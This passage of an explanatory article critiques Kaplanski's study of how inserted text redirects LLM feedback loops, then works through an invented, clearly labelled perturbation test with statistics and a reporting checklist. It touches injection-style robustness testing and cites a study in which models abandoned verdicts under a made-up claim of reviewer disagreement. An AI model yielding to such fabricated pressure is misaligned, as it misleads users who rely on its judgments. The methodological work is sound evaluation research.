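To compare endings, Kaplanski turned the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers (here 1,536) that are similar for texts with similar meanings. "The bridge needs repairs" would be close to "The bridge requires maintenance" and far from a cake recipe. Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the state in each round, or six to seven outputs, then sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters with a standard method. The cluster in round 29 counted as the run's end state. If a loop alternates between two wordings, as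 in the cycles Wang and colleagues found, both can therefore count as a single end state.

Clusters don't measure correctness. "The bridge may need repairs" and "The bridge needs repairs" would probably fall into the same cluster, so this test would miss the loss of "may". A change of cluster can also be mainly a change of tone. When a separate model described the append loop's clusters, they differed more in style than in subject. Some contained sentimental stories, others policy discussion or technical tutorials.

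### Four ways to count a move

Kaplanski measured the effect of an insertion in four ways:

- Raw switching is the share of perturbed runs that end in a different cluster from a twin, which is an undisturbed run from the same opening.
- Net switching is raw switching minus the noise floor, here the share of undisturbed twins that end in different clusters from each other.
- Lasting departure is the share of runs that change cluster when the text goes in and end outside their original cluster.
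- Settling is the share of runs that change cluster when the text goes in and end in that same new cluster.

Suppose a run is in cluster A in round 14 and cluster B in round 15. If it ends in B, it has both departed and settled. If it ends in C, it has only departed, and if it returns to A, it has done neither. Raw switching depends only on whether the run and its twin end in different clusters. A run that left A for B and stayed there therefore doesn't count as a raw switch if its twin also drifted to B.

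The paper defines raw switching in two incompatible ways. One definition compares a run's ending with the cluster that run was in before the insertion. The other, used in the step-by-step procedure and the results section, compares the run's ending with its twin's ending.

The published figures probably compare each run with its twin rather than with its cluster from 15 rounds earlier. In the pilot experiments, every undisturbed control has a switching rate of exactly 0%. That would follow if each control served as its own twin, but would be surprising under the other comparison. If the controls are their own twins, the zeros don't measure the noise floor.

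The choice matters because the floor comes from comparing pairs of twins. If raw switching were measured against a run's own earlier cluster, the right floor would be how often undisturbed runs leave that cluster by the end, which the paper doesn't report.

### Sixty-seven minus thirty-five

The table shows results from the main experiment, with 200 runs for each size of insertion. The noise floor was 34.7%.

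| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Settled in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

When 400 tokens were inserted, 134 of the 200 runs (67%) ended in a different cluster from their twins. With a floor of about 35%, about 70 runs would have done so without any insertion. Subtracting these leaves an effect of about 64 runs, or 32%. Reporting only the 67% would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

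The floor also changes the meaning of Kaplanski's best-known figure, that about 40 tokens are enough to switch half of the runs. With a floor of 35%, the insertion has to add only 15 percentage points to reach half. The figure is also imprecise, since three methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens and the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242. The interval's lower end is below the smallest insertion tested, so the estimate does not meet Kaplanski's own condition for claiming a well-located threshold.

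The interval is wide partly because there were only five families of openings, and they seemed to respond differently. In a pilot, the switching rate for philosophical openings rose from 10% with 20 tokens to 90% with 200, then fell to 50% with 400. For emotional openings, it was 40% with 200 tokens and 10% with 400. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs, so some of the differences may be chance.

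The floor is also less certain than the paper suggests. Kaplanski gives an interval of 31.0 to 38.6%, based on 600 pairs of runs. But four runs from each of 50 openings make only 300 different pairs, and the calculation counts each one twice. With 300 pairs, the interval is about 30 to 40%. Even that is too narrow, because every run belongs to three pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

### What a difference of 32 points can mean

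The effects of chance and the insertion don't simply add up, as subtracting the floor assumes, because a run that would have ended up different from its twin anyway can't be counted for both. With a floor of 35%, net switching therefore can't exceed 65 points. Kaplanski nevertheless puts the halfway mark at 50 points and stresses that no insertion reached it.

Suppose the inserted text sends half of the runs to a different cluster from their twins and has no effect on the rest. Raw switching is then

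$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 67.5\%,$$

and net switching is 32.5 points. So the result for 400 tokens, which looks well short of halfway, is what one would expect if the text had moved half of the runs.

The same numbers also fit an explanation in which the text only erases the influence of the opening, without giving the runs a new direction. Suppose a loop has three clusters, and 80% of undisturbed runs from any one opening end in the same "home" cluster, with 10% ending in each of the others. Two undisturbed runs from the same opening then end in different clusters with a probability of $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 34\%$. If an insertion erases the influence of the opening, so that runs end in each cluster equally often, a perturbed run matches its undisturbed twin one time in three, and raw switching is 67%.

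In general, if undisturbed runs from an opening end in cluster $i$ with probability $p_i$ and perturbed runs with probability $q_i$, then

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad \text{raw} = 1 - \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

When the opening no longer matters, the $q_i$ are the same for every opening, and the raw switching rate depends on how the runs spread over the clusters. With 12 equally common clusters instead of three, erasing the opening would have given a rate of 92%.

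In the invented loop, the insertion can move every run, yet the rate still can't pass 67%. This undermines Kaplanski's interpretation of the plateau near 67% as a sign that about 31% of the runs can't be moved.

A tester can pair undisturbed runs from different openings to estimate how often runs would end apart if the insertion erased all of the opening's influence. A rate of about 67% would match the plateau and be consistent with complete erasure, while a rate of 90% would mean the opening still has some influence after the insertion. Kaplanski has published the runs, so anyone could check this without generating new ones.

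### Runs that moved without jumping

When 400 tokens were inserted, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster in that round. By the end, 32 of the 69 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one, and 24 were in a third. Kaplanski concludes that most raw switching isn't durable.

The published counts suggest that the inserted text affected more than the 69 runs that jumped. Even if all 69 ended differently from their twins, at least 65 of the 134 switches must have come from the 131 runs that didn't jump. That is about 50% of those runs, compared with the 35% expected by chance. The text therefore seems to have influenced many runs gradually, through the outputs that followed it.

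Lasting departure and settling both require a jump in round 15, so these runs count as neither. The 16% figure for settling covers only sudden, lasting moves, and it probably underestimates how many runs ended somewhere else because of the insertion.

The percentage also depends heavily on how the tester defines a cluster. In the same runs, settling at 400 tokens was 10% with four clusters, 16% with 12, and 39.5% with a method that looks for dense regions and sets the number of clusters automatically. When Kaplanski kept 12 clusters but embedded only each round's output instead of the last 4,000 characters, it was 27%. All four figures are below half, which supports the general conclusion, but the highest is about four times the lowest.

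### Does a longer memory make the move last?

In the main experiment, the model received only the last 12,000 characters of the text, and Kaplanski then repeated the experiment with the full history. According to the paper, lasting departure reached about 36% at 400 tokens with the 12,000-character limit, while with the full history it passed 50% near 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80%. The last column of this table, which isn't in the paper, gives the share of jumping runs that stayed out of their original cluster.

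| Tokens inserted, full history | Jumped | Lasting departure | Settled | Stayed out, of those that jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% | 76% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% | 78% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% | 77% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% | 77% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% | 81% |

Kaplanski attributes the gap to the limited loop, which he says loses the inserted text within 10 to 15 rounds and then returns to its old course. That doesn't fit the lengths the paper gives. The inserted 400 tokens take up about 1,600 characters and the 14 rounds after them add about 8,400, so the inserted text was still among the last 12,000 characters when the run ended. By then the loop had lost its opening and most of what it wrote before the insertion, which should make it harder to return to the old course.

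The gap also appears too early for memory to be the cause. At 400 tokens, 68% of the runs with full history jumped in round 15, compared with 34.5% of those with limited memory. But the limit didn't remove any text until about round 19, so the two experiments were the same up to the jump and their rates should have been about equal.

After the jump, memory made little difference to where runs ended. With limited memory, 56 of the 69 runs that jumped (81%) ended outside their original cluster, compared with 78% with full history. Those 56 are 28% of the 200 runs, so the paper's figure of 36% doesn't match its counts.

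The gap more likely arose because Kaplanski seems to have fitted the clusters separately in each experiment. In a later check, refitting the clusters to a larger set of texts cut the share that settled after 1,500 tokens from 51% to 19%, although the runs were the same. The method that looks for dense regions also found jumps in 68.5% of the limited-memory runs, almost exactly the rate with full history.

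A fair comparison would use the same clusters for both loops. Memory might still matter, particularly with insertions above 400 tokens, which Kaplanski tested only with full history.

The largest insertions also distort the results. A passage of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters long, so it fills the whole stretch of text that Kaplanski embedded. The cluster assigned in round 15 therefore reflects only the inserted passage, and nearly every run jumps whatever the model does. Lasting departure then measures little more than how often a run ends outside the cluster it was in before the insertion, which undisturbed runs sometimes do too. The paper gives no noise floor for this measure, so some of the 75 to 80% may be ordinary drift.

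At every insertion size, 76 to 84% of the runs that jumped did not return. Larger insertions made a jump more likely but didn't clearly make a return less likely.

The settled share rose to 51% at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32% at 2,000 and was 41% at 3,000. To see whether the dip would last, Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 rounds and scored them with the same clusters. The three shares were then 53%, 46% and 46%, so much of the dip came from stopping at round 29. Kaplanski reports adding lasting departure as a measure only after seeing the dip, so a new experiment should confirm the result for that measure before anyone relies on it.

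### Related, unrelated and repeated text

The content of the inserted text mattered as well as its length. In a pilot with 50 runs of each kind, text in the loop's own style switched 54% of runs, an encyclopedia-style paragraph on another subject switched 24%, and a string of random words switched 18%. Text in the loop's own style also switched the most runs with four clusters and with the method that looks for dense regions. Lengthening the unrelated text from 20 to 400 tokens made little difference, with the rate staying between 18% and 26%.

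All the rates for unrelated text are below the 35% floor, so subtraction gives a negative effect of 9 to 17 points. The floor probably doesn't fit the pilot, which was a separate experiment, since the result would otherwise mean that inserting random words makes two loops more likely to end alike than leaving both alone. According to the paper, a perturbed run and its twin also started from the same random seed, while the pairs behind the floor used different random numbers. Sharing a seed could keep two runs similar for longer, which would make the floor too high. A floor is valid only if its pairs differ from the experiment's pairs in nothing but the insertion.

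Repeated text caused lasting departure less often than varied text. Kaplanski normally built insertions longer than one output by joining passages from several runs. In a comparison with 50 runs for each size, Kaplanski instead repeated a single passage to the same length. The rate of lasting departure was 54 to 58% with repeated text and 74 to 79% with varied text. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from a single repeated message.

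About the same share of runs settled in the new cluster with both kinds of text. The extra runs that left their old cluster with varied text therefore ended in some third cluster, not the one the insertion had put them in. Varied text may have scattered the runs more without moving them more strongly in any one direction.

This experiment doesn't test the simple model of fixed and random changes, although the result seems to contradict it. In that model, a repeated push moves a text further than varied ones, but the pushes are spread over many rounds. Here all the repetition was inside one insertion.

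In dialog loops, where a curious user talks to a helpful assistant, unrelated text appeared to have a strong effect at any length. The switching rate was 62% with five tokens, 70% with 20 and 58% with 400. Such a high rate that doesn't rise with the amount of text may mean that dialogs often diverge even without injected text. Kaplanski measured this chance divergence only in the append loop, so the size of the injected text's own effect on dialogs is unknown.

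Dialogs also seemed to become harder to redirect over time. The same 80-token insertion switched 78% of runs when it was made in round 15 and 52% when it was made in round 25. Kaplanski interprets this as the dialog becoming fixed on a course. But an insertion in round 25 leaves only four rounds for its effects to develop, and the last 4,000 characters of the run still include text from before the insertion. A fairer test would follow every run for the same number of rounds after the insertion.

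### When the inserted text becomes the state

In the pilots, 94 to 100% of replace-loop runs switched, even when the insertion was a string of random words. Replace loops thus appeared to have almost no resistance, but this result follows almost entirely from the update rule. A replace loop keeps only the model's output, and the inserted text takes the place of that output, so the inserted text is all the model has in the next round, whether or not it influenced the model.

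In the bridge example, this is like replacing the latest paraphrase with a paragraph about gardening and asking the model to keep paraphrasing. The loop would then produce text about gardening, but that would not be evidence that the model is easily distracted from bridges.

To separate the two effects, Kaplanski also showed the model the inserted text without storing it. The text came before the model's usual input for one round, and the loop stored the model's output as normal. The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each condition ended differently from their twins.

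| Loop | 80 tokens, stored | 80 tokens, shown only | 200 tokens, stored | 200 tokens, shown only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continuing a text | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrasing | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarizing and then negating | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

When the inserted text was shown but not stored, switching fell by 60 to 80 points in the replace loops and by 14 to 34 points in the append loop. The append rule keeps the earlier history even when it stores the inserted text, so there was less of an artefact to remove.

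The remaining 12 to 32% also depends on more than the model's susceptibility. The model can carry part of the inserted text into its output, which the loop then stores. How long that text lasts depends on the task and the update rule, since an append loop keeps the output while a replace loop rewrites it in every later round.

Chance could also explain much of what is left. Kaplanski compares these rates with the 35% floor, but that floor comes from the append loop, and undisturbed paraphrase loops might diverge more or less often. In both replace loops, the longer text switched fewer runs than the shorter one. With 50 runs in each condition, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that more inserted text has more effect.

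The comparison leaves out a common case in which the model reads a passage and also writes some of it into a summary that replaces the history. Kaplanski proposes testing all four combinations of exposure and storage but hasn't done so. The results suggest that security tests should check both how an agent first reacts and whether it returns to its task in later rounds.

### How far the results carry

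The study has a single author, and its main figures come from GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have replaced. Kaplanski repeated the basic comparisons with GPT-4.1 nano, another small OpenAI model, from April 2025. Text in the loop's own style again switched more append runs than random words did (38% versus 18%). In the dialog loop, random words switched 94% of runs, compared with 54 to 56% for GPT-4o mini.

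That repeat didn't include the noise floor, the lasting measures, the comparison between storing and showing, or the series of insertion sizes that produced the 40-token figure. An automated check confirms that 103 numbers in the paper match its result tables, which guards against copying errors but not against a poor choice of measure.

No independent replication seems to have appeared, but two forum posts describe related work. *Mapping LLM attractor states* presents a simple method for finding the patterns a model settles into and testing how stable they are. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports settled patterns in models from other developers, including Olmo, an open model that in some runs fell into exact two-step cycles of empty courtesies. Loops built on other models therefore probably settle too, but these findings don't show how much text would move them.

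A replication would be cheap. Kaplanski estimates that generating all the runs again would cost about 200 dollars and embedding them another 30.

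## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a small, irrelevant addition to a model's input does more harm when it appears in every round than when it appears only once. The test described here and all its results are invented. Results from real studies appear with the name of their source.

As in EvaLooop, the model writes a function from a description, then writes the next description from that function. The test uses 200 short programming tasks and runs for ten rounds. Unlike EvaLooop, it keeps only the function's name fixed and continues after a failure.

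The perturbation is a one-sentence note above the description, such as "We mostly work with short lists." The notes come from a pool of ten, and none of them changes what the function should do.

### Four arms

The evaluator runs the same 200 tasks in four versions, or arms:

- The clean arm has no notes. Any fall in its pass rate comes from looping alone.
- The fixed arm gives each task one note and puts the same note back every round. Its gap from the clean arm is the effect of a constant push.
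- The redrawn arm picks a new note from the pool every round. The amount of disturbance is the same as in the fixed arm, so the gap between them comes from repeating the same note.
- The single arm has a note in round one only. It tests whether the loop repairs, keeps or enlarges a single disturbance.

The three arms with notes start from the same notes, so the evaluator can run their first round once and then branch, which makes their round-one pass rates equal by design. If the fixed change had been capitals and the random one typos, a gap at round ten might have come from the kind of change rather than the repetition.

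### From pass rates to growth

| Pass rate (invented) | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| Fixed | 88% | 79% | 70% | 60% |
| Redrawn | 88% | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| Single | 88% | 84% | 81% | 78% |

Looping alone cost 10 points, since the clean arm fell from 90% to 80%. The effect of a perturbation in round $t$ is the gap from the clean arm in that round, and its growth is the change in that gap:

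$$E(t) = \text{clean}(t) - \text{perturbed}(t), \qquad \text{growth} = E(10) - E(1).$$

| Arm (invented) | Effect at round 1 | Effect at round 10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| Redrawn | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| Single | 2 points | 2 points | 0 points |

A one-pass test would have shown only the 2-point loss, and the notes would have seemed nearly harmless. By round ten, the loss with the fixed note was ten times as large. The single arm's results suggest that the loop doesn't enlarge one early disturbance, so most of the fixed arm's loss probably comes from repeating the note. Perhaps the model starts to write "for short lists" into its descriptions, and the note then reinforces the phrase every round.

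### How certain is a gap of six points?

The redrawn arm ended 6 points below the clean arm, which is 12 tasks out of 200. If the arms were separate samples, with different tasks in each, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{200}} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}.$$

The effect is 6 points with a margin of error of 8, so the interval includes zero. But this calculation ignores that both arms used the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends first calculating the difference for each question, which cancels out the difficulty of questions that are hard for everyone.

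In the invented results, the redrawn arm lost 10% of the tasks (the clean arm passed them and the redrawn arm failed them) and gained 4%. The other 86% came out the same in both arms. The margin is now

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.04 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 5.1 \text{ points},$$

so the effect is between about 1 and 11 points. The evaluator got the smaller margin without running anything extra, but needs the result for every task and not only the totals.

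These formulas need many tasks to be accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of a single model with 100 questions and found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small paired tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that an older method by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases, and that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. The Bonett–Price method adds one lost and one gained task before calculating the interval. Here it gives 0.7 to 11.2 points instead of 0.9 to 11.1, so the choice of method hardly matters with 200 tasks.

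The number of comparisons matters more. For paired pass-or-fail results, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which estimates that chance alone would split the 28 changed tasks at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 about 2.4% of the time. But the evaluator compared three arms with the clean one, which makes it more likely that at least one difference this large would arise by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that can correct for every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's, doubles the second-smallest of three such probabilities, which raises this one to 4.8%, barely under the usual 5% limit. With the same correction, the stricter exact version of the test would give 7.1%. The 6-point effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is not strong.

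### The margin for growth is wider

Growth is a difference between two differences, so it carries the uncertainty of both.

| Comparison (invented) | Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean arm, round 1 against round 10 | 14% | 4% | 10 points | ±5.7 |
| Any note against clean, round 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 points | ±3.4 |
| Fixed against clean, round 10 | 24% | 4% | 20 points | ±6.8 |
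| Redrawn against clean, round 10 | 10% | 4% | 6 points | ±5.1 |
| Single against clean, round 10 | 7% | 5% | 2 points | ±4.8 |

If a note's effect on a task in round one is uncorrelated with its effect in round ten, the two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the redrawn arm that is $\sqrt{5.1^2 + 3.4^2} \approx 6.1$ points. The margin would fall to about 4 points if every task affected by a note in round one were still affected in the same way in round ten. An evaluator who has the task-by-task results should calculate the growth for each task and compute the margin from those figures.

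Suppose the evaluator decided before the test that growth of up to 5 points is acceptable. An arm fails if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points and passes if the whole interval lies below.

| Arm (invented) | Growth | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 points | 10 to 26 | Fails |
| Redrawn | 4 points | –2 to 10 | Undecided |
| Single | 0 points | –6 to 6 | Undecided |

The single arm's result is undecided even though its measured growth is exactly zero, because 200 tasks are too few to rule out growth of 6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with the same safeguard: researchers decide in advance what range counts as "no difference". The method also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. In a loop, a second clean arm measures this noise floor.

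How many tasks would settle the redrawn arm's growth? To have an 80% chance of detecting true growth of 4 points, the evaluator would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.196}{0.04^2} \approx 960 \text{ tasks},$$

where 0.196 is the variance of the growth from one task to the next. It is better to do this calculation before the test, with figures from a small pilot.

### More seeds or more tasks

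A cheaper-looking option is to run the same 200 tasks again with new random seeds, so that the model samples different outputs and the redrawn arm gets different notes. New seeds help, but only up to a point. The variance of the measured effect has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(D + \frac{P}{K}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $K$ the number of seeds. $P$ is chance variation between runs of the same task, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. $D$ is data noise, which exists because the notes really do more harm to some tasks than to others. Extra seeds shrink $P$ but leave $D$ alone. Suppose that each makes up half of the redrawn arm's variance at round ten:

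| Tasks (invented test) | Seeds | Loops per arm | Margin on the 6-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±4.0 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.3 |

For the same number of loops, adding new tasks reduces the uncertainty in the result far more than rerunning the same tasks with new seeds, because extra seeds can't show how the result would change with 200 other tasks.

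Whether that matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. A company that will only run these 200 tasks needs the first, and can estimate it just by rerunning the tasks with different random seeds. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, points out that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

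Repeating questions is more useful for comparing models on shared questions than for estimating accuracy itself. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so repeats help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that asking each question three times on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending the same budget on more questions and then on different prompt wordings. Messing was estimating accuracy itself, so differences in question difficulty contributed fully to the error, whereas much of that variation cancels in Wang's comparisons. A four-arm test is closer to Wang's case, so a few seeds are worth running once the evaluator has run out of good tasks.

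Miller's example has 198 questions, almost the same number as the invented test. Going from one to ten samples per question reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation mistakenly uses a data variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even unlimited samples would only reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 5.7 points.

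Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. In another of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, greedy decoding removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise is the same as with one sampled answer per question, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it.

Running each of the 200 tasks with five seeds produces 1,000 loops, but still only 200 independent tasks. If the evaluator treated each loop as a separate task, the margin would come out at 2.3 points instead of the correct 4.0. Averaging each task over its seeds and comparing the 200 averages avoids this error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and *evalci* avoid it by resampling whole questions. However, Arawjo warns against using resampling methods with fewer than 100 items, because most of them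 give intervals that are too narrow.

### Choices that change the verdict

The invented loop continued after failures. Suppose it had instead stopped each task at its first failure, as EvaLooop does. Suppose also that the share of tasks still running at round ten was 70% in the clean arm, 52% in the fixed arm and 58% in the redrawn arm. The fixed note's effect would be 18 points, about as before. The redrawn notes' effect would double from 6 to 12 points, because every new note is another chance to fail and later recoveries no longer count. Stopping at the first failure suits a system in which one bad function halts production, while continuing suits one in which only the final version matters.

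The score also depends on what each function is compared with. The benchmark's tests check every function against the original task. If the evaluator instead checked whether each function behaved like the one from the previous round, the fixed arm might score 96% at round ten even though 40% of its functions failed the tests, because a wrong function that behaved the same way in both rounds would pass.

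A one-turn test can misidentify which challenge will change the most verdicts over a longer conversation. In one part of *Jagged Judges*, nine models gave a verdict and then faced ten turns of challenges, with their earlier answers still in the conversation. After one turn, the most effective challenge was a made-up claim that three reviewers disagreed. It left about 73% of verdicts unchanged, compared with about 80% for arguments that another model tailored to the conversation. The made-up claim stopped changing more verdicts at around turn four, but the tailored arguments continued to change them, and by turn ten only about half of the verdicts challenged this way remained.

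The evaluator should therefore choose the number of rounds before running the test, based on how the system will be used. Someone who picks the most striking of ten rounds afterwards can make almost any perturbation look important.

A half-life, the number of rounds until the pass rate halves, is easy to report, but it assumes that the pass rate falls by the same proportion each round. In the invented data, the clean arm's half-life is about 53 rounds when calculated from rounds one and ten, and about 30 when calculated from rounds one and three. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the rounds that were run.

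An average over all rounds hides how scores change from one round to the next. A loop that falls steadily from 90% to 60% has the same average as one that stays at 75%, but only the first is getting worse. The curve for each arm takes little space, and readers can calculate other summaries from it. If a report needs a single number, the change between two rounds chosen in advance suits this question best.

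### Common faults and how to spot them

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No unperturbed loop | The report gives only the fall from the first round to the last | Run a clean arm for the same number of rounds |
| One seed | A second clean run differs from the first by as much as the claimed effect | Repeat every arm with several seeds |
| A changed prompt format | A large gap in round one, or many outputs the software can't read | Run the perturbation software with an empty note |
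| A judge that shares the model's errors | The judge's scores stay level while tests or human readers find more mistakes | Have people label a random sample from every arm, including late rounds |
| Text cut off by the context limit | Input length stops growing, and the longest tasks fail together | Log the length of every input and flag every cut |

The score fell 14 points with the redrawn notes, from 88% to 74%, but it also fell 10 points in the clean arm, which had no notes. Without that arm, the whole drop would seem to come from the notes. One seed isn't enough even at temperature zero, because hosted models have hidden nondeterminism.

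Formatting errors are easy to introduce by accident. The code that inserts a note might also remove the blank line between the instruction and the description, and the evaluator would then be measuring the effect of the missing line. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. To check for this, the evaluator can insert an empty note, which should give the same result as the clean arm.

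Some format and length problems come from the model's host. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a misconfigured chat template, the layout that marks who is speaking, can degrade a model without any obvious sign in the total scores. Providers may also offer different context lengths for the same model. The guidance suggests comparing a small first run with published scores.

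The invented test doesn't need a judge model because programs can be checked by running them. Most loops over ordinary text do need one, and the choice of judge can affect the score more than everything else. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences connected with the three judge models accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Averaging over more judges reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not of an error they all share.

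Even a judge that agrees closely with human readers can produce a false finding. Arawjo's simulations used scores on a five-point scale, and for several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A judge can agree with people on nearly every text and still be slightly biased towards one arm, and with a large sample that bias looks like a significant effect.

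Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the judge's error on a labeled sample from its overall pass rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge passes 78% of all outputs at round ten. On a random 50 of them, it passes 39 and people pass 34. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on that sample, so the corrected overall rate is 68%. The correction has its own margin of error, which the report must include. In a loop, the evaluator also needs labels from both early and late rounds, because a judge that is accurate on early text may pass too many later outputs that have become fluent but wrong.

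### Reporting checklist

- State the question, the main comparison, the number of rounds and the acceptable growth, and say whether you fixed them before the test.
- Name the model version, the provider, the date, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the context limit.
- Print the full prompt, the update rule and anything pinned. Say exactly where and when the perturbation enters.
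- Give the number of tasks, seeds and rounds separately, and say whether a task continues after a failure.
- Show the curve for every arm, including the clean one, scored against the original.
- Report the effect at the first and last rounds and the growth between them, each with a paired margin of error.
- Give the numbers of tasks lost and gained, the result of a repeated clean arm, and every comparison you made.
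- For a judge model, give its name and prompt, the human labels and the correction.
- Count the refusals, the unreadable outputs and the inputs or outputs that hit a length limit.
- Keep the complete text of every round, with the code version that produced it, and publish the results for each task.
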